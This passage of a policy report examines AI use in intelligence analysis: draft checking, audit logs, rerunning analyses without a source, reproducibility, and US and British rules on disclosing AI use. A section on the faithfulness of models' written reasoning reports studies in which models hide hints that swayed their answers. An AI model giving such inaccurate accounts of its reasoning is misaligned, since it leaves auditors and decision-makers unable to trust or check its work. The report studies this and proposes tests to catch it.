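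The argument does not show that AI makes framing worse. Analysts in 1962 assumed that putting missiles in Cuba would be out of character for Moscow, and in 2002 almost all analysts shared the same starting assumption about Iraq. A model asked for ten explanations might have included one they had missed. An agency could test this by giving the same reports to two groups of analysts, letting only one group use AI, and counting how many plausible explanations each group considered. It would also need to check whether the AI group's explanations were more alike.

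### Using AI to check the draft

Defenders of AI can reply that the same software could check every draft for missing sources and neglected alternatives, which overworked human editors cannot do. Ellis described this use when he said AI coworkers would compare drafts with tradecraft standards. A checking program could compare each sentence with the report it cites and flag a claim with no citation, a "may" that has become an "is", or a judgement presented without an alternative.

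The best evidence that this could work comes from the study of lost qualifiers. Belem and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge which of two texts expressed more certainty, and compared its answers on 240 pairs with those of 129 people. The model's correlation with the group's average view was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.34 for the average person's correlation with the rest of the group. This suggests a model can spot these changes about as well as one ordinary reader, but ordinary readers disagreed a lot. The participants were also recruited from an online panel and were not intelligence analysts.

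Even a fairly good checker would miss some errors. Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, four of which have lost an important caveat. A program that catches 80% of such losses and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims would raise about seven flags, roughly three of them correct. An analyst could review these in a few minutes. But the program would find all four losses only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and an analyst who trusted it might stop looking for the rest. If the same model wrote and checked the draft, it might also miss the errors it was most likely to make.

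The CIA has a set of rejected assessments that it could use to test a program that checks reports, but they would be a poor basis for training one. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised for failing tradecraft standards and lacking political independence. A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds written over a decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The administration had promised to remove an alleged left-wing bias from the agencies, so a program trained to reject similar papers might learn to flag unwelcome conclusions as well as bad sourcing.

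The 2002 papers on Iraq would make a better test. A program comparing the White Paper with the classified estimate could probably have flagged the missing "we judge" and the unexplained dissent on drones. It could not have detected from those two documents that the CIA had the wrong thickness for Zippe's centrifuge walls. To catch that error, it would have needed the Energy Department's papers and some way to determine that they were more reliable.

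None of the accounts of Ellis's speech mentions results from a trial of AI checking, and Ratcliffe cited none in June. An agency could run one fairly cheaply by taking 100 old assessments with sourcing that specialists have verified, deleting a caveat or swapping a citation in half of them, and giving all 100 to analysts working with and without the assistant. The important results would be how many planted errors each group found, how many sound passages it wrongly changed, and whether analysts using the assistant missed errors they would otherwise have caught.

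## Could AI make analysis easier to audit?

Software that helps analysts write an assessment can also record how they wrote it. In 2026 several writers on intelligence proposed giving decision-makers access to that record. The most ambitious proposal, The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, comes from people who are building an intelligence programme around AI. They would replace the finished document with a "searchable, indexable, and auditable log" that customers could query through a chat system.

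Their main argument is that a finished document leaves out much of the analysts' work, such as the alternative explanations they considered. They propose that analysts record each judgement as data when they make it, with no one able to revise it later. Once the outcome was known, the agency could give each judgement a Brier score and trace a mistake to the assumption behind it. The writers concede that a log does not by itself make analysts more accurate and that their method has no long track record. They also have an interest in promoting the system, since they are building it.

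Other proposals would keep the document and add a record of how AI was used. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) wants analysts to separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. She also wants agencies to keep audit logs and review cases in which AI led to a mistaken judgement. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes extending the sourcing standards to cover prompts, the data a model received and the reasons for choosing that model.

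### What a log could contain

Besides data lineage, a log could cover what analysts considered and left out. For the missile brigade, it might look like this:

| Logged item | Example | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | "Brigade preparing to fire", but never "flood" | What did nobody look for? |
| Documents read and rejected | Two flood reports, set aside as too old | Did analysts leave out contrary evidence? |
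| Hypotheses | Firing, exercise, escape from flood; the last dropped on Wednesday | What else could explain this, and why did analysts reject it? |
| Prompts and outputs | "Summarise signs of an imminent launch" | Did the wording of the request favour one answer? |
| Model version and settings | Version 4, temperature 0 | Could someone repeat the analysis? |
| Edits | A manager changed "possibly" to "probably" at 18:40 | Who made the judgement more certain? |

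The most valuable entries in a log are probably the rejected documents and hypotheses, because they don't appear in the finished text. But a log covers only the work people do on the system, not their conversations.

### Removing a source

With the right entries in the log, software could repeat an analysis without one of its sources. Take some invented numbers for the brigade. Analysts start with even odds that it is preparing to fire, and they have four independent reports. The driver's account has a likelihood ratio of 6, a satellite picture 1.3, an intercepted call 1.2 and a local newspaper story 1.1. Multiplying all four gives odds of about 10.3 to 1. The software then removes one report at a time:

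| Report removed | Odds of firing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 to 1 | 91% |
| Driver's account | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Satellite picture | 7.9 to 1 | 89% |
| Intercepted call | 8.6 to 1 | 90% |
| Newspaper story | 9.4 to 1 | 90% |

A president who asks "What happens if the driver is lying?" can learn at once that the estimate falls from 91% to 63%. If the president would raise the alert level at 70%, the decision depends on whether the driver is telling the truth. A document that cited four reports might not show this.

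The 63% estimate is based on the assumption that a lying driver would tell the same story whatever the brigade was doing, so his report would carry no information. If his own security service had sent him to spread false alarms, the story would be evidence against a launch, and a likelihood ratio of one-half would lower the estimate to 46%.

Deleting the driver's report also does not remove his influence on the analysts. Curveball's stories changed how specialists judged the evidence on Iraqi chemical weapons. If analysts gave the satellite picture a ratio of 1.3 only because they already believed the driver, someone who has not read his report should judge the picture again.

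Real analysts seldom have numbers like these. A ratio of 6 might come from a record in which similar sources reported a departure before 6 of 10 past launches and during 1 of 10 quiet periods. One more false report would halve the ratio to 3 and lower the estimate to 84%. Analysts would also need a defensible starting probability and evidence that the sources were independent. Most questions that leaders ask have too few past cases to count. The ratios would then be analysts' judgements, and an agency might have to score them for years to find out how good they were. Even rough ratios could show which source mattered most.

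The CIA did something similar by hand in its *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which examined the judgement that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, but readers could not have learned from those numbers that this judgement relied mainly on one highly classified report. The reviewers found that without that report, the judgement rested on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on the logic that harming Hillary Clinton helped her opponent. They thought this reasoning plausible but too weak for the "high confidence" that the CIA and the FBI had expressed.

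The reviewers also found that the assessment cited part of a credible report but left out a part suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent. They reported this eight and a half years after the assessment. Officers told them that nobody had carried out the usual review in 2016 because it was too politically sensitive.

### Human analysis as a baseline

People can give sincere but wrong explanations of their own judgements. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that the position could have affected their choice. An analyst who says a particular intercept was decisive could be mistaken in the same way.

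Political pressure can also keep disagreement out of the record. In March 2025 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" its assessment that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That finding weakened the legal case for deporting alleged members. According to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Kent later wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

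The written standards worked, in that the council kept its conclusion and printed the FBI's partial dissent, but the acting chair still lost his post. CSIS offers a more innocent explanation for Kent's emails, that he wanted the council to consider new interviews with detained migrants, and ODNI called the press account of them "false and fabricated". The public knows about the emails only because someone leaked them. A log of every request to change a draft would provide a record without a leak.

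Curlee gives an example of cruder interference. In Baghdad in 2005, an American general used her laptop to delete a graph of rising attacks, an hour before he was due to speak to the president. A log of edits would have recorded the deletion but might have attributed it to her, because she was logged in.

It is hard to say how common such pressure is. Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity In Intelligence Analysis*, an ombudsman's account of earlier surveys and evaluations, found it rare. It also predates Trump. A former defence analyst quoted by The Intercept (2024) described "politicization by omission" under Barack Obama, when analysts left out subjects that might displease their superiors. More recently, the number of CIA employees worried about political influence has risen significantly, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, though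 it is unclear how many people answered the survey behind that claim.

### The retractions of February 2026

The dispute over the 19 intelligence products that the CIA retracted or recalled in February 2026 shows what a log might and might not settle. The agency withdrew 17 and recalled two for revision, according to IANS's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns*. The CIA published redacted versions of three, which covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020) and women's role in white extremist movements (2021). *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased* (Stimson, 2026) reports that an administration official said most of the others concerned diversity, equity and inclusion.

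Ratcliffe said the three papers fell short of the agency's "high standards of impartiality". Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed, saying he had sent back such reports for years because they "contain no intelligence" (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). C-Fam, a socially conservative campaign group, complained more specifically that the paper on contraceptives relied mainly on organisations that stood to receive the funding it discussed.

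Critics who read the three papers found no such failure. Brian O'Neill, who used to review the President's Daily Brief, writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the papers contained clear judgements, cited their reporting and did not recommend policy. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, points out that the 2021 paper covered groups named in the first Trump administration's own counterterrorism strategy. He also thinks later events bore out its warning about women as recruiters and propagandists.

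Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to who had made the decision. He argues in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) that intelligence professionals should judge analysis, and that a politically appointed board seemed to be dictating what was acceptable. The board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who had disputed the agencies' findings on Russia.

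The CIA announcement did not explain which standard each product had failed, so the critics have the better case on the published papers. People outside government cannot judge the other 16, which they cannot read. A log could help with C-Fam's complaint, because a reviewer could remove the interested groups' figures and check whether the conclusion still held, but it could not settle whether the CIA should write about contraception at all.

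A log could also make political pressure worse by giving officials a searchable record of which analysts had doubted a favoured conclusion, including doubts that never reached a finished paper. O'Neill expects analysts to respond to the retractions by hedging. With a log, they might also stop typing their doubts. Curlee wants Congress to require that a written rationale for any recall be sent to the intelligence committees and that dissents be preserved. Those rules would need to cover the log too, or a director could withdraw it along with the report.

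### Whether a model's reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store that text. The text is useful to an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that affected the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Among models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from about 40% to 90%. The results depend partly on the counting method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

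Young also found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An agency that stored only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgments.

Even when an AI's written reasoning is truthful, it may not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models solve maths problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step. In one solution, the model checked its work in two passages that looked almost alike. The first did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the solutions were poor at identifying the important steps. These steps were more common in harder problems, so written reasoning may matter more in intelligence work than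 in easy maths, but nobody has shown that.

The best reply is to treat a model's stated reasons as claims to test. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes another, which inserts an error into the reasoning and measures the effect on what follows. If a model's stated reasoning attributes its 91% to the driver's report, an auditor can delete the report and run the model again. If an analyst's prompt mentioned that the White House expected an attack, the auditor can delete that remark too. Neither test relies on the model's account of itself. An auditor can't do the same with a human analyst, who would still remember the driver's report.

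The Cipher Brief proposal treats models' explanations as unreliable, so it uses the log to record human judgements instead. But those records are open to the same doubt as the shoppers' explanations.

### Repeating the analysis later

A rerun is hard to interpret if the answer can change when the input hasn't. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warn that setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes the main cause that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified. Servers process prompts in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. The company corrected this and got 1,000 identical runs from a small model, but lost about 60% of the processing speed. Other engineers later cut the loss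 to about 34%.

An agency with its own hardware could therefore get exactly repeatable output. Even without exact repeatability, reruns may produce similar output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which more than 98% of the output was identical under fixed settings, although the wording of prose varied in its own tests. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation matters most where the model gives a word a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. In an assessment, one such word choice could be between "likely" and "roughly even chance".

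Running each version many times helps separate the effect of the driver's report from chance variation. If 20 runs with the report gave estimates of 86–95% and 20 without it gave 55–70%, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from 91% to 88% after a single rerun would be weak evidence that the report mattered.

Sometimes the model is no longer available. Defense One reports that a government-wide ban on Anthropic's AI tools forced the American military's Indo-Pacific Command, which had relied heavily on them, to work faster towards being "model-neutral". An agency that holds a model's weights can archive them, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one disk. An agency that rents a model can keep its prompts, settings and outputs, but may be unable to run it again. Giving the same reports to a newer model would test whether the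 conclusion was sound, but would not explain why the old model reached it.

### Answers during a crisis

An inquiry needs a complete, unaltered record and can spend months reading it, but a leader in a crisis needs a few answers quickly. In the study by Du and colleagues, a model's reasoning on one maths problem could run to more than 1,000 steps. Reading them at five seconds a step would take well over an hour, whereas officers had about six minutes to reject the false warning of November 1979.

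If software prepared answers to the most likely questions before the assessment went out, nobody would have to read the log. These answers could include the table of removed sources, the best-supported alternative and any unresolved objection. But they would cover only the questions someone foresaw. If no analyst had thought of a flood, a president who asked about one would have to wait for new analysis.

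A contributor to The Cipher Brief imagines an ambassador who has 30 minutes before a meeting and uses an AI system to test an assumption against other scenarios. The contributor also acknowledges that analysts may get a machine's findings in seconds but wait hours or days for other agencies to check the sourcing. The ambassador could therefore get an answer that nobody had validated. Waiting hours or days for that check would have been tolerable for much of the Cuban crisis, but not during a missile warning.

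Secrecy would slow auditing further, because the restrictions on every report in a full log, including the rejected ones, would apply to the log itself. According to the CIA review, most of the people working on the Russia assessment in 2016 were cleared to see its key report only at their single coordination meeting. Software with access to everything could run the removal test and show a less-cleared adviser only that one source accounted for 28 of the 91 points. The adviser would know what to ask, but would still need to reach someone who knew the driver and could say whether he was likely to be lying.

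## American and British rules on disclosing the use of AI

An adviser won't ask how an assessment depends on a model without knowing that a model contributed to it. Since January 2025, American agencies have had a general duty to tell readers when one did. The duty has broad exceptions, and its legal status has been less certain since June 2026. Britain's published standards contain no equivalent duty.

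### Notice under ICD 505

Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. Besides setting out how staff mark the classification of a model's output, the directive requires agencies to tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI. Under Trump, ODNI amended the directive to reflect his orders against diversity programmes but kept this requirement.

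The directive does not define "substantially influenced". Using a model to draft the judgement on the missile brigade clearly counts. It is less clear whether using one to translate an intercepted call counts, or to rank 20 reports so that the two about flooding come last. The ranking could affect the judgement more than the drafting, and the analyst might not notice.

The rule also covers only the agencies' own AI. If an ally writes a report with its own model, ICD 505 does not require the Americans who pass it on to label it. Curveball's reports reached Washington through an ally. For free public AI that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, the directive's only rules concern risk management. An analyst could therefore ask a free chatbot why a missile brigade might leave its garrison and adopt the answer, and ICD 505 would not require the analyst to mention it.

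### When agencies may withhold notice

Agencies need not give notice if "operational, sources and methods protection, or security considerations prevent notification". These exceptions exist for good reasons. If a leaked label revealed that software had searched millions of calls for the brigade commander's voice, he would stop using the telephone.

But these reasons for withholding notice are strongest for the newest and most secret methods, which may supply the only evidence in a crisis. Suppose the only sign that the brigade is about to fire comes from a model that matched the commander's voice in a poor recording. The agency withholds notice that AI was used, to protect the method. The president reads that "an intercepted call indicates" a launch and has no reason to ask how often the software confuses two voices. The agency would probably have disclosed the use of AI if the evidence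 had come from a well-understood detector examining a commercial photograph.

The president is cleared to know about the method, so the need to hide it from other readers is a poor reason to hide it from the president. The word "prevent" supports a narrow reading, under which a briefer would still have to give notice in person if a written label was too risky. But ODNI does not state this explicitly. The directive also does not specify who may withhold notice, or require that person to record why. By contrast, an agency that waives one of the minimum practices for managing AI risk must report the waiver to the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer within three days. Requiring agencies to report withheld notices in the same way would at least make it possible to count them.

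Without a count, readers cannot tell what a missing label means. Here is an invented example:

| | Quiet month | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 100 | 100 |
| Substantially influenced by AI | 40 | 80 |
| Notice withheld | 4 | 40 |
| Assessments without a label | 64 | 60 |
| Share of unlabelled assessments that used AI | 6% | 67% |

A leader could learn during quiet months that an unlabelled assessment is almost certainly human work, but in the crisis that assumption would be wrong two times out of three.

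### Challenges, traceability and audits

ICD 505 requires that intelligence staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI's findings when appropriate, and holds them accountable for analysis that uses those findings. This protects an analyst who thinks the detector has mistaken a lorry for a launcher. The president can reject any intelligence, but needs someone else to test it. An analyst at a second agency could test the AI's findings only if they knew the first agency had used AI. Without disclosure, the people best placed to challenge those findings may therefore be unable to use their right to do so.

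Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They decide what is practicable, and could reasonably conclude that nobody can trace what a model learned in training. They must keep a record of the links between outputs and inputs but don't have to show it to readers, so a president who sees a watermark would still need a briefer with access to that record to identify the inputs.

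The directive requires agencies to audit their AI "periodically" but sets no interval. Agency staff must be able to review and verify the results, but agencies do not have to share them with readers. If an audit in October found that the detector misses launchers under snow, a president relying on it in January might never be told.

The directive also provides for a central registry of models that staff across the agencies can search, with separate registries for the most sensitive ones. The registry would be most useful if labels gave the model's name and version. Engineers who found a fault in version 4 could then look for every labelled assessment that had used it, which they could not do if the watermark read only "AI-assisted".

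### Citing AI used with open sources

The rules are much more detailed when analysts use AI with open-source intelligence (OSINT), which comes from public information, such as news and social media, and from data that companies sell, such as satellite pictures. These rules are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024. The official text is in the agencies' public database, under *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025). Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public.

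According to Pangea Research's guide, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so readers should know the model's training data, accuracy and known weaknesses.

A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* gives these items for an AI-assisted source:

- the name of the tool or system;
- performance figures, such as precision and recall;
- the origin of the training data;
- the model version and relevant settings.

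Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. The checklist also includes standard citation details, such as the classification marking, source type, author, title, publication date, location and date of access. Pangea Research adds that when a company resells someone else's data, analysts should identify the original owner, where the data is hosted and any changes made to it.

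A citation for the missile brigade might look like this, with invented companies and an illustrative layout:

> UNCLASSIFIED. Commercial satellite image. Northmere Imaging, "Garrison, east vehicle park", 12 January 2026, image 0417, Northmere archive, accessed 13 January 2026. Original owner: Orbit Nine. Changes: Northmere sharpened the image. AI tool: LaunchSpotter (computer vision), version 4.1, alert threshold 0.90. Training data: commercial images taken in summer. Performance: precision 92%, recall 95%, in tests on garrisons.

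A careful reader would notice that the detector was trained on summer pictures but used on one taken in January. The reader could also see that the precision figure applies only to garrisons and would be much lower in a search of a whole region. But a leader who reads only the key judgement would miss both points, because the citation would probably be in an endnote.

A full assessment must describe the quality of its sources, but a daily media summary only has to identify them. Analysts must keep a copy of a fast-changing source for at least a year if it helped shape their conclusions. Zubic notes that the period is longer for long-term products such as National Intelligence Estimates.

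ICS 206-01 does not cover AI used with classified data. A former Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis, so a secret assessment that uses a commercial picture should still cite the detector. But if the same detector examined a picture from a secret American satellite, the analyst would follow ICD 206, which, as Pangea Research points out, does not explain how to document an AI tool. The reader might then learn the detector's error rate for the commercial picture but not for the secret one, even if the judgement depended on it. Agencies may have classified rules that cover such cases.

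### The position since NSPM-11

In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) with a companion framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

It is debatable whether "associated guidance" includes ICD 505. ODNI wrote the directive partly to advance NSM-25's goals, and based its impact assessments and minimum risk practices on NSM-25 and its framework. But the directive's legal authority comes from the National Security Act, a 2022 statute on AI and an older executive order, not from NSM-25. Trump also told intelligence agency heads to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if he had just abolished them. The rules on notice,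 traceability and audits therefore probably remain in force until ODNI changes them, while the parts that borrow from NSM-25 need a new basis.

There is little direct evidence on whether ICD 505 is still in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* marks withdrawn directives, and ICD 505 is not marked. But the latest change on the list dates from March 2025, more than a year before NSPM-11.

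The published text of NSPM-11 does not require anyone to tell readers when AI has been used. In it, Trump requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. A leader could still receive an unlabelled AI assessment even if all these requirements were met. Trump's stated aim is faster adoption, and he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump was giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

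Trump also ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy and a classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline or whether either document covers notice of AI use. Agencies must then align their own rules with the policy and review them every year, so ODNI could strengthen or remove the duty in ICD 505.

### What Congress requires and may add

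Duties set by Congress are more secure because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the director to set rules for evaluating, auditing and documenting AI models, and to review them every year. In December 2025 Congress added standards for testing models in proportion to their risk, including models that translate text or recognise objects. These provisions do not require anyone to tell readers that AI was used. That duty comes from a directive, which a new director could rewrite.

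The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate on 20 May, would require fuller labels on every AI output used to develop intelligence useful for lethal targeting. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the director would have to set a labelling policy for the agencies that produce such intelligence. Each label would give the model, the task it performed and a contact for questions about its data and performance, and would have to stay prominent for anyone who later handled the data on the agencies' systems. The provision lists no exceptions.

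The contact is probably the most useful part of the label. In 1962 General Carter could not fully explain to Bundy how the CIA had verified the missiles, but he knew who could. However, the bill suggests an agency's chief AI officer as the contact, and someone with ten minutes to approve a target may not be able to reach that officer. The label might also disappear when someone moves the data to a military system outside the intelligence agencies or describes it aloud. A warning that the brigade is about to fire might not count as targeting intelligence, in which case a president could learn more about how AI located the launchers than about how it concluded that they were a threat.

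| | ICD 505 | ICS 206-01 | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Data produced or substantially influenced by the agencies' AI | AI used with public and commercial data | AI outputs behind intelligence for lethal targeting |
| Reader learns | That AI contributed | Tool, version, settings, training data and performance | Model, task and a contact |
| Status | Directive, probably still in force | Standard under ICD 206 | Proposal, as of May 2026 |

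Under another provision, the agencies' AI officers would study whether to identify all intelligence that AI generated or "materially modified", and how to keep that identification with the intelligence as it moves between agencies. ICD 505 already requires notice for much of this material, so the committee may doubt that the notices stay attached when the material is copied.

The bill would also fund research, if money is available, on how the agencies' AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation. Researchers would examine judgements that neglect alternative explanations and decisions made too quickly for independent checks, and would simulate some of these cases. The simulations could test the link to escalation, which the British exercise did not test.

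### The position in Britain

Britain has no public rule requiring that ministers be told whether a model contributed to an assessment. The Turing Institute's proposal on when to tell leaders about AI is close to the American test of substantial influence, but the British government has not included the proposal in its public standards.

The difference could matter when the two countries share intelligence. If British analysts used a labelled American report in their own paper, the published British standards would not require them to keep the label.

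### Do labels help?

A label disclosing the use of AI can reveal circular reporting that neither agency has noticed. Suppose American and British analysts separately report that a launcher has left the garrison, and both used LaunchSpotter 4.1 on the same commercial picture. A president would probably think the two reports confirmed each other, although a single software error could explain both. Labels that named the tool and its version would give the president's staff a reason to check.

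Critics can object that labels will become routine. If the CIA builds AI into all its analytic platforms as planned, nearly every assessment might soon have one. Suppose 10% of assessments influenced by AI contain a serious error, compared with 5% of the rest. If 20% of assessments have a label, the overall error rate is 6%, and seeing a label should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious error from 6% to 10%. If 95% have a label, seeing one should raise the estimate only from 9.75% to 10%. A missing label would then be more informative, since it should lower the estimate to 5%, but only if agencies seldom failed to label assessments influenced by AI.

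Labels may also lead readers to discount evidence from an AI that was more accurate than human officers. In the Israeli experiment, participants' wariness of AI disappeared when they received more detail, which suggests that a bare label is riskier than a detailed one. An interviewee in the British study feared instead that people would trust AI too much. Neither study tested labels on finished assessments, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

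The most serious objection is that readers cannot judge quality from a bare label. "AI-assisted" could describe a detector that is right 99% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time, and it could describe a translation or a judgement about the commander's intentions. An unlabelled assessment is not necessarily better, since people made the errors in the 2002 estimate on Iraq without AI.

Analysts could answer much of this criticism by adding a sentence to the main text whenever a key judgement depends on AI: "Software identified the launcher, one in four of its alerts in winter tests was wrong, and without the software we would put the chance of firing at 45%, not 70%." A leader would see such sentences less often than watermarks and could use them to decide whether to wait for another picture. The full citation could stay in an endnote.

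To write that sentence, analysts would need winter test results and time to redo the estimate without the detector, and in an urgent warning they might have neither. They would also have to keep the error rate out of widely circulated copies, because an enemy who learned it might move the launchers when it snowed. A bare watermark is much less useful, but software can add one almost instantly, and it at least gives the president's staff a reason to ask what the AI did.
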